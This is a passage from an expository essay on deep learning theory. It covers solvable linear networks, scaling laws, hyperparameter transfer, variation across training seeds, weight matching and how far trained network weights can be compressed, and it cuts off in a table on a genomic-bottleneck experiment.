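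The solution also does not determine the individual weights. Any rotation of the modes across the hidden units gives the same output, and the random starting weights determine which rotation the network ends up with. The theory therefore predicts how similar the hidden layer's representations of two items are, but not what any one hidden unit responds to.

*Neural networks* (2023) calls an exact solution for networks of any depth, trained on data of any structure, a gold standard for understanding deep learning. Linear networks come close to this standard but are too limited for most real tasks. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely, even though their weights didn't line up with the modes. A nonlinear network trained on the same task also followed the curves fairly closely. Saxe and his co-authors warn that the nonlinear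 network's agreement is "likely to be problem dependent", so it is weak evidence about networks that recognise photographs or write text.

### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, compares deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator, a simple system that physicists can solve completely and use to think about harder ones. It argues that a theory of training is emerging from five bodies of work: solvable cases, simplifying limits, empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose before training), and phenomena that recur across very different networks.

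The most studied limit is infinite width, in which the number of units in each layer grows without bound. Theorists can then describe the units by a probability distribution instead of tracking each one. Whether the network develops new features depends on how they shrink the weights as the layers widen. If they divide the last layer's starting weights by the square root of the width, the other weights barely move during training and no new features develop, but if they divide by the width itself, the features change to suit the data.

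Lillicrap and Kording object that averaging removes what a network has learned. The infinite-width limit partly answers this objection, because a distribution over units can preserve that knowledge. But the distribution can be as complicated as the knowledge itself.

One of the empirical laws concerns sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. Once h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train ordinary networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η (100 at a learning rate of 0.02) and stays near that value, yet training doesn't break down. Theorists can explain why the sharpness stops rising, but they don't yet have a quantitative explanation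 of why it rises in realistic networks.

According to the paper, the emerging theory of learning mechanics should start from the equations of training and make quantitative predictions about the course of training and the network's internal representations, final weights and performance. It shouldn't try to describe everything, because a theory as detailed as the thing it describes would not be useful.

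Unlike Richards and colleagues, the paper counts the data as a separate component. It argues that the field needs both a theory of the structure in the data and a theory of how networks learn that structure, in response to critics who say the field needs only the first.

### Predicting a scaling law from text

As language models train on more text, their loss, the average error in predicting the next token, falls along a smooth curve, an example of a neural scaling law. The part of the loss above some floor is roughly proportional to P^(−α), where P is the number of training tokens and α is a constant. Engineers use such curves to decide how much data a model needs, but for years they could find α only by training models and fitting a curve to the results.

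Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive α from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. They find that it falls roughly as n^(−β). A model can use a token n places back only if it can detect this correlation in its training data, where random noise has a size of about P^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives the greatest usable distance:

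n* ∝ P^(1/2β)

The other property is how much the earlier text helps. The remaining uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives a loss above the floor of

P^(−γ/2β)

so α = γ/2β.

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Cagnetta and his co-authors measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give α = 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which give α = 0.141. Ten times as much data should remove about 35% of the avoidable loss on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText. They then trained transformers of two designs from scratch, and the measured curves agreed with these predictions within the margins of error over most of the range they tested.

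This result is striking because they didn't adjust any constant to fit the learning curves. But it depends on training more than the formula suggests. They estimated γ from the errors of a trained language model at different context lengths, because counting every possible context of even ten tokens is impractical. Several architectures, including some that aren't transformers, gave nearly the same value, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text.

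The architecture and learning rule don't appear in the formula and matter only through an assumption that the network quickly learns to use whatever context is within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. For a suitable deep network, the exponent depends on the text, so the same recipe of objective, learning rule and architecture produces different scaling laws from different data. Most of the explanation here comes from the data, which the recipe leaves out, even though a scaling law is often taken as evidence that the recipe explains a model.

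The experiments covered usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Cagnetta and his co-authors leave open whether the theory works at that scale. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* mentions their work as recent progress, but says that no framework can yet predict these exponents reliably across realistic settings.

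### Tuning a large network on a small one

The learning rule and architecture matter much more in theories of hyperparameters. A badly chosen learning rate can ruin a training run. Trying many values on a model with billions of weights is too expensive, so engineers would like to find the best value on a small model and use it for the large one.

When networks are set up in the usual way, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network often fails on a wider one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by roughly a factor of ten as its width grew from 256 units to 8,192. A linear network with one hidden layer shows why. Each training step changes every weight a little, and the output adds up the effects across all the hidden units. In a layer 32 times as wide, these changes can add up to about 32 times as much, so a step that suited the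 narrow network is far too large for the wide one.

The remedy, called the maximal update parametrization, adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that a training step changes its activity by about the same amount at any width. The best learning rate then stays nearly constant as width changes. *Tensor Programs V* describes tuning a model with 40 million weights and copying the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for that size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as the main training run.

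Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, 2025) tuned separate settings for 13 types of module in a model with 50 million weights. They then used the same settings, adjusted only by their scaling rules, for a training run with about 600 times as much computation. That run was 1.32 times as fast as one with a single set of tuned values for the whole model. The best learning rate didn't carry over to longer runs without a correction. Under their proposed rule, a run on four times as many tokens with the same batch size needs half the learning rate.

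A few scaling rules work over such a range, which is good evidence that training has regularities that can be stated briefly. But the rules predict which settings will train a network well and don't explain how the finished network answers a question. *Tensor Programs V* also cautions that settings may not carry over to different data or tasks. The underlying mathematics describes networks of infinite width, so it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

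### Averages and particular behaviours

Most of these theories predict aggregates: the loss over many examples, the singular values of a matrix, or the sharpness of the whole loss surface. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* says the theory's main aim is to describe "coarse aggregate statistics". A forecast that the average loss will fall by 5% can be accurate without showing whether the model will get better at grammar or at chemistry. It is even less useful for predicting whether the model will give dangerous advice in an unusual situation, because rare cases barely affect the average.

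The salmon example shows that a theory of training can sometimes predict a particular behaviour. The prediction is possible because the whole dataset fits in a table with seven rows and four columns, and a linear network can learn only from the correlations in that table. For a language model, nobody knows which statistics of the text would play the same role. The 2026 paper lists finding them as an open problem, along with finding solvable models that are deep and nonlinear in a general sense. The list of statistics for a large model might be short enough to reason about, or it might be too long, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect.

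The paper describes learning mechanics as one of several fields needed for this work. It compares learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and, at a further level, the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. A purely mathematical theory will have trouble with questions about meaning, such as what makes a photograph a picture of a dog. Interpretability researchers can study such questions directly, though their results are still mostly qualitative. They also find mechanisms in trained networks that theorists can try to derive.

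This division of labour is a more modest claim than saying that the objective, learning rule and architecture are the best available explanation of a trained network. Physics limits what a heart can do, but a doctor who wants to know why a patient's heart is failing examines that heart. The comparison with physics and biology is also partly a hope, because those two fields have long helped each other, while learning mechanics is only beginning to take shape.

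Researchers can study by experiment how a network's objective, architecture and learning rule affect the trained result, even without an equation that links them. They can change one of the three and retrain the network fairly easily, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of a brain. Yang and Wang recommend such retraining whenever a trained network leads to a scientific conclusion, to find out which of the choices the conclusion depends on.

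## Experiments on how far the recipe fixes the network

If a recipe of objective, learning rule and architecture explains some property of a trained network, other networks trained with the same recipe should have that property too. Researchers can check this by training a network many times on the same data and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. If a property differs between runs, the recipe alone doesn't explain it. If all the runs share a property, it could come from either the recipe or the data, since both stay the same, so these experiments can provide evidence against the recipe view more easily than for it.

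### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started from the same pretrained model, with about 110 million weights. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the roughly 2,300 starting weights of a small classifier on top.

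On 9,815 new examples from the same source as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and his co-authors then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentences designed to catch models that accept a conclusion just because all its words appear in the premise. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would score 50%. No copy scored above 4% on passive sentences, where "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers". What the copies had in common could explain why they all failed on passives, but not why one handled most of the swaps and another handled none.

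Some of the measured difference between runs is noise from using a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was 0.21. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the networks. The variation in the HANS result is far too large to be test noise. With 1,000 sentences of each type, chance would produce a standard deviation of about one point, while the copies' scores on swaps had a standard deviation of 17 points.

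D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this problem is common. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Such models may still behave differently elsewhere. One of their illustrations is a simple epidemic model, in which early infections grow at the rate

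β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 per day. But if nobody is immune at the start, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. Someone who fits the model to early data has no way to choose between them, so the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

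D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its rank on the altered ones. They also pretrained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times. On a task of identifying what a pronoun refers to, all 100 fine-tuned models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed considerably in how far they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

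D'Amour and colleagues found more mixed evidence in medical models. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the usual test. For a model that classifies skin conditions, accuracy seemed to vary more for two common skin types, but sampling noise could explain one of these differences. The researchers describe the skin analysis as exploratory.

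Underspecification differs from mistakes that the data encourage. In one earlier case, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles. Ink predicts cancer in such photographs, so using it improves predictions on the training data in every run, and a description of that data explains the mistake. Such a description can't explain a mistake that only some of the runs make.

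### Pretraining a language model ten times

These experiments used models that are now old, and most repeated only the last stage of training. More recent work has repeated all of pretraining for models that generate text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family of language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 runs used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, but each seed gave the text a different order and the model different starting weights.

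Much of the course of training was the same in every run. Information about grammar and meaning began to appear in the models' activity after about 1,000 of the 143,000 steps and levelled off after about 10,000. Small classifiers trained to read properties such as part of speech from this activity did about equally well across seeds. Two models can hold the same information in different forms, so these similar scores are limited evidence that the models agree.

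Models trained from different seeds agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On multiple-choice science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 63%. κ was higher near step 1,000, at around 0.7, but the researchers suspect that all the models were then choosing the same wrong default answer. Models this small get many of the questions wrong even at the end of training, so part of the disagreement may come from different guesses on questions that none of them can answer.

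In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss jumped suddenly and accuracy fell well below that of the other eight. Statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, became abnormal long before the scores dropped. But predicting the final score reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much computation. At this size, the recipe and data made a normal model likely but did not guarantee one.

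The experiment stops at 410 million weights because of the cost. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-weight models that another team trained in 2024, but that team hasn't released the intermediate versions. It is therefore uncertain how closely repeated runs of a much larger model would agree.

### Different solutions in recurrent networks

Neuroscientists often train a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself at each time step, on a task that they also give to animals. They then analyze one trained network to form a hypothesis about the brain. This only makes sense if another training run would lead to a similar hypothesis. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that networks trained with identical settings can reach qualitatively different solutions, which fall into a few types.

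In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what makes networks trained on the same task reach more or less similar solutions. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: remembering the last signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating a sine wave, and tracking a position from speed and direction. In each condition they trained 50 networks to nearly the same error and compared them in three ways. For behaviour, they measured how much error varied between networks when a trial or delay lasted twice as long as in training. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network's activity over time and measured how far apart the rules were after rotating them to match as closely as possible. For weights, they measured the distance between two networks'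 recurrent connections after reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible.

| Change in training | Dynamics across runs | Weights across runs | Behaviour across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for complex weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

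Feature learning here means how much training changes a network's internal responses from the random ones it started with. The first two rows matter most for compression. Harder tasks led to more varied weights but more similar dynamics, so a description of the dynamics might apply to many networks whose weights have little in common. This is some evidence for a useful level of description between the weights and the recipe, but it depends on the measure. The same four factors didn't have the same effects when Huang and colleagues compared the geometry of the networks' activity instead of how it changes over time.

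The penalty in the last row is an extra term in the objective that favours sparse or simple connections. How far a recipe fixes the result therefore depends partly on the recipe, and engineers can choose one that leaves less to chance.

Later work has found more variety among trained networks, but also some features that recur. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to push training away from its usual solutions by penalising a new network if a linear formula can predict its activity from that of earlier ones. The resulting networks still solved the tasks, but they held information in constantly changing activity instead of the usual stable states. Some did better than the usual solutions under difficult new conditions. The tasks allow more solutions than ordinary training finds, so the ordinary recipe does narrow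 the range. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to produce several brain-like rhythms developed more than one internal structure, but in most runs the group of units behind the slow theta rhythm stayed largely independent of the other groups.

### Matching hidden units between runs

Comparing weights directly exaggerates the differences between runs, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The first unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second unit has −1 for both, so the network returns whatever number it receives. A second network with the two units swapped does the same, but averaging their weights position by position gives all zeros, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Swapping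 the units back before averaging recovers the original network.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, did this for networks of realistic size. ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 equivalent orderings, so nobody can try them all. One of their methods takes a layer at a time, finds the ordering that best lines up its weights with those of the other network, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. They then move in a straight line from one set of weights, A, to the other, B, and record the loss barrier:

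max over t of L((1 − t)A + tB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

with t running from 0 to 1. A barrier of zero means that no mixture of the two networks has a higher loss than their average. After matching, the barrier disappeared for independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. On ImageNet matching reduced the barrier but didn't remove it.

Reordering isn't enough for transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also allows rotations and other changes that preserve the network's function, and reports that this gives paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained copies of GPT-2 and between image transformers. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), straight paths usually fail on the raw weights but often work once researchers account for such symmetries.

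Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed good solutions that no reordering can connect in this way. Ordinary training seems to avoid these solutions, so the similarity of trained networks depends partly on the learning rule as well as on the architecture. This supports the recipe view, but only modestly, because the average loss can stay low along a flat path even when the networks at its two ends answer individual questions differently.

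Matching can't remove disagreement in outputs, so the κ of 0.5 between Pythia seeds would be the same after perfect matching. The weights of McCoy's copies of BERT also show a real division. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies fall into two separate regions of low loss, one containing copies that use syntax and the other containing copies that mostly ignore word order.

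The weight distances in recurrent networks are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues' measure allows for reordered units but not for reversed signs. Their units use the tanh function, and because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, including its bias, leaves the network's function unchanged. Some of the distance that remains after matching may therefore not reflect any difference in what the networks compute.

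### Recovering the recipe from a network

Engineers write the recipe for an artificial network, but neuroscientists who want to explain the brain by its recipe have to infer it from the brain. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues used artificial networks to test whether the learning rule can be inferred. They trained 1,056 networks of ten architectures on four tasks involving images or sounds, and each network used one of four learning rules. Two of the rules were common forms of gradient descent. The other two were feedback alignment, which Lillicrap helped develop, and information alignment. These two replace the step of backpropagation that sends errors back through exact copies of the forward connections, which seems implausible in a brain.

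The researchers recorded summary statistics of the weights and activity throughout training, such as averages and variances, and trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from them. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right more than 99% of the time for each rule. A linear classifier was right between 42% and 77% of the time, depending on the rule, compared with 25% for guessing. The approach also worked on architectures that weren't in the classifier's training data. When the researchers measured only some of the units or added noise, activity statistics remained more reliable than weight statistics. This is encouraging for neuroscience, since activity is much easier to record than synaptic strength.

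But the method needs measurements from many points during learning. Nayebi and colleagues cite work by Kunin and colleagues, who found that average activity in the visual cortex of adult monkeys wasn't enough to distinguish many types of learning rule. The classifier can also output only four learning rules, so it will be wrong if the brain uses a different one. And nobody has examples of brains with known learning rules to train it on.

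Recovering the objective is harder for a mathematical reason. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, point out that infinitely many objectives have their minimum at the same weights. If training ends with a single weight at 3, for instance, the objective could be (w − 3)², (w − 3)⁴ or any other function that is lowest at 3. Watching the weights change gives more information, but it isn't enough either. A small change ΔW lowers an objective L whenever

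(∂L/∂W) · ΔW < 0

that is, whenever it points at least partly downhill. Suppose that two weights start at (1, 1) and the first falls to 0.9. This lowers w₁² + w₂², but it also lowers w₁² + (w₂ − 5)², although the two objectives disagree about where the second weight should end up.

Bredenberg and Savin conclude that a learning rule fits a family of objectives, and that choosing one of them reflects the theorist's preferences. Experiments can still rule out some families. For example, Bredenberg and Savin mention that learning from a teacher's corrections and learning without them may change synapses in distinguishable ways. Their conclusion adds to the doubts of Saxe and colleagues about inferring the brain's recipe from how well a trained network matches the brain. Experiments that follow the brain while it learns, preferably under several conditions, would be much better evidence than such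 a match.

### Explaining a single network

Together, the recipe and the data fix a network's average accuracy, the timing of the main stages of its training and, on harder tasks, much of its dynamics. Adding the seed and the settings gives the full training specification, which also determines whether a particular copy of BERT will handle swapped sentences. As with AlphaGo Zero, though, the specification alone doesn't give the answer. Someone would have to think of testing swapped sentences, then train the copy and test it.

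Even when every run agrees, the reason may be unknown. All 100 of McCoy's copies gave the wrong answer on the same 526 ordinary examples. McCoy and colleagues attributed some of these errors to doubtful official labels or questions that required counting. But they couldn't say why every copy also failed to recognise that "Clearly, yes" implies "Obviously, the answer is yes". Training another hundred copies would confirm that the mistake is reliable but wouldn't reveal its cause. Networks can also reach the same answers by different methods, as some trained on modular addition do, so we have to look inside a particular network to find the method it uses.

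## Experiments that compress the parameters

Nobody can prove that a trained network's weights have no short description, but engineers have searched for shorter descriptions for decades because a smaller network needs less storage and computation. Whenever they shrink the weights and the network still works, they set a new upper limit on how long a description has to be. Almost all of their methods alter the weights slightly, so the result describes a network with nearly the same function, not the exact weights.

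### How engineers shorten a network

Take a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others. At 32 bits each, its million weights take up 32 million bits.

Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, and often retrains the rest to recover lost accuracy. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published a version in 1989. The file must then record the remaining weights and their positions. If a layer has a million 32-bit weights and pruning keeps a tenth of them, the values take 100,000 × 32 = 3.2 million bits and the positions about 0.47 million, so the layer shrinks by a factor of 8.7.

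Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values. With 16 values, each weight needs 4 bits, so the layer's 1,000,000 weights take 4 million bits, an eighth of the original 32 million. Pruning can be combined with quantisation. The 100,000 weights left after pruning then take 400,000 bits for their values and 470,000 for their positions, a total of 870,000 bits, or about 1/37 of the original size.

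Low-rank factorisation keeps only the strongest modes of a weight matrix. Storing n modes of a matrix with d₁ rows and d₂ columns takes d₁n + n + nd₂ numbers. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, keeping 100 modes reduces the count from a million to 200,100, about a factor of 5. The factorised version is larger than the original if it keeps 500 or more modes.

Distillation discards the large network's weights and trains a smaller network to imitate its outputs. If the smaller network's layers are half as wide, a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights is replaced by one with 500 × 500 = 250,000, a quarter as many. The smaller network may compute the same outputs by a different method.

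Training in a random subspace restricts learning from the start. The weights are

w = w₀ + Pz

where the starting weights w₀ and the fixed random matrix P both come from a seed, and training changes only the short list z. If z has 1,000 numbers, the layer takes 1,000 × 32 = 32,000 bits plus the seed and some code, a factor of nearly 1,000. The length of the shortest z that reaches an agreed level of performance is the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

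Lillicrap and Kording drew on early results of this kind for their figure of about 100,000 free parameters for ImageNet networks, though they noted one possible exception. At 32 bits each, 100,000 parameters take up 400 KB. They also cite the 2016 paper on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier reported to match AlexNet's accuracy with 50 times fewer parameters and a file of under half a megabyte, nearly 500 times smaller than AlexNet's 240 MB. Both sizes are still about a hundred times the length of the training code. But half a megabyte is less than the 1.5 MB of ImageNet labels, so a network of that size can't have stored every label as an arbitrary fact.

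Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Aghajanyan and others on fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights. Adjusting only 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a task. Those 200 numbers fit in 800 bytes, but they describe only the change to the model, so using them also requires the original 335 million weights. Urdshals and colleagues consider it unclear how the small number needed for fine-tuning relates to the complexity of the pretrained model.

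### Bits per weight in language models

Developers commonly train language models with 16-bit weights. The easiest way to shrink such a model is to round the weights once training is over. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models, rounded them to several precisions and found that the rise in loss roughly follows

δ = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

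Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, P the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the results. Because a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight. Each bit removed per weight multiplies the damage by the same factor, so a model trained on ten times as many tokens needs a × c × ln 10 more bits per weight to keep the damage the same.

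With enough training data, further training increases the damage from rounding the weights by more than it lowers the loss, so a model trained for longer is worse after rounding than one that stopped earlier. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same rounding destroys more of it. They offer this as an intuition, but it fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that the weights fill up with information from the world.

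Most of these models were small, with between 30 and 220 million weights, though Kumar and colleagues checked their predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion. Their experiments used up to about 1,000 training tokens per weight, while Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, used about 2,000. They warn that small differences in implementation can change the fitted constants substantially, so the shape of the formula is more reliable than any limit calculated from it.

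A model can adapt to coarse weights if engineers round them throughout training. Kumar and colleagues find that low precision then acts like a reduction in the number of weights:

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/g))

where g is another fitted constant. Some teams have trained large models with only two or three allowed values per weight, which takes 1 or about 1.58 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a similar rule to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights, trained on 8 to 50 billion tokens. Even the highest possible ratio in that range is only about 60 tokens per weight, so these models are weak evidence about how far a heavily trained one can shrink.

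The precision at which quality falls also depends on what the test measures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, filled models with as many made-up facts as they could hold. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training lost none of the stored knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits destroyed about two-thirds of it. These models were hard to compress because they had no spare room. By contrast, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention work in which language models kept much of their usefulness at fewer than 2 bits per weight. Going from 16 bits to 2 shrinks a model by a factor of 8, so one with 7 billion weights takes up 1.75 GB.

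### Shrinking the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether the learning coefficient λ, which sets the length of the code in their theorem, also predicts how far a trained model can be compressed. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at various points between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each one, they clipped the weights to a range from −m to m, rounded them to evenly spaced values in that range, and chose m to keep the loss as low as possible. They then looked for the smallest number of allowed values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5.

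They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend at around that point, and other tolerances gave similar results. The tolerance is generous, because a model whose loss rose by 0.5 would be noticeably worse to use. In the usual units (nats), that rise means the model gives the correct next token, on geometric average, only e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of its previous probability.

They estimated λ by a separate procedure. A random process moves the weights around near their trained values, and the estimate is

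λ̂ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the process avoids high loss. If many directions matter to the model, the loss rises quickly as the weights move, and the estimate is high. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

As training went on, the estimated λ rose and the models needed more allowed values per weight. The relation between the two was close to linear over long stretches of training, and a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation in each model. Urdshals and colleagues left some saved models out of these fits. They also ignored everything after step 90,000, because the original training runs seemed unstable there.

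The agreement between two such different measurements suggests that both reflect how much of the weights the model is using. But both also rise with training time, and a plot of the number of allowed values against the training step looks much the same, so the 98% fit within one model is weaker evidence than it seems. Comparing models trained for equally long with different values of λ would be a better test.

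The other methods gave less consistent results. With low-rank factorisation, a higher λ usually went with less compressible weights, but in the largest model the relation flattened out late in training. Urdshals and colleagues also removed randomly chosen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and retrained the remaining ones for 1,000 steps. The resulting curves were so irregular that the researchers didn't compare them with λ.

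The estimates of λ are also far too low to be taken literally, since they are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. By the formula that Urdshals and colleagues use for rounding, all the weights together need about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε is the tolerated rise in loss. With ε = 0.5, a model that can write fluent English would need only a few hundred bits, fewer than it takes to store a long sentence as plain text. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the main problems with the method. They compare estimates only within one model, assuming that the errors are similar throughout its training. Their results show that longer training makes Pythia models harder to compress, in line with Kumar and colleagues, but don't establish how short the shortest description is.

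### How much a weight can store

Measurements of memory capacity come closer to a lower limit. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so there was no pattern to learn. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how many fewer bits it would take to encode the sequences using the trained model.

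The total saving rose with the number of sequences, then levelled off at about 3.5 bits per weight for models trained with 16-bit weights and 3.8 for models with 32-bit weights. Doubling the precision increased the saving by only 9%, so most of the extra bits in a 32-bit weight hold nothing the model has memorised.

The lower bound for memorised random labels applies here too. A 16-bit weight that holds 3.5 bits of random data can shrink by a factor of at most about 4.6, unless someone has a short program that generates the data.

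A network trained on real text may contain less. When Morris and colleagues switched to web pages, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Given still more text, they stored less about each passage and got better at predicting text they had not seen. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at about 7 TB, nearly 2,000 times as much, so the model can't have stored more than a small part of it word for word.

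Allen-Zhu and Li used facts instead of random strings. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained models on short biographies of them. The employer determines the place of work, so only the other attributes and a pronoun are chosen at random. Those choices take about 48 bits per person and the name adds a few more, for a total of about a billion bits for 20 million people.

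After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models held 2 bits of knowledge per weight, whatever their size or shape. After 100 exposures, they held only 1 bit per weight. Unlike text memorized word for word, this knowledge could also be used in other forms, such as answers to questions. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

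Real training data are much less orderly. When seven-eighths of the text was useless, the capacity for useful facts after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token at the start of the useful text reduced this loss to a factor of 2.

Other measurements give different constants. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for transformers that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per weight or more for an adapter, a small set of weights added to a trained model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier results of 2 to 4 bits per weight, and an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1,000 billion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. Capacity depends on the data and the training, so 2 bits per weight isn't a general law.

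All these studies still support part of the argument from a complicated world. No formula produces the birthdays of unrelated people, so a model that stores them needs bits for each one. If a model held 14 billion bits of independent facts, no description of it could be shorter than 1.75 GB. At 3,000 characters a page, that would fill about 2,000 books of 300 pages.

A list of facts, such as a telephone directory, can be long and still be easy to understand. Each fact is easy to read, and the mechanism that looks facts up might be much shorter than the list itself. The part of a language model that is hardest to compress could therefore be the easiest to explain. These experiments don't show how much of a model consists of such facts and how much consists of things that are harder to explain, such as the many rare patterns that matter in Go.

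### Generating a network from a smaller one

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested Zador's idea of compressed wiring rules on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave every unit in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, which represents the genome, takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all of the large network's weights.

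The researchers train the large network briefly on its task, then train the small one to reproduce the large one's weights. They replace the large network's weights with this imperfect copy and repeat the process, 500 times for handwritten digits. Finally, they test the large network using the weights the small one generates, without further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Reduction | Accuracy as generated | Accuracy after ordinary training |
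|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

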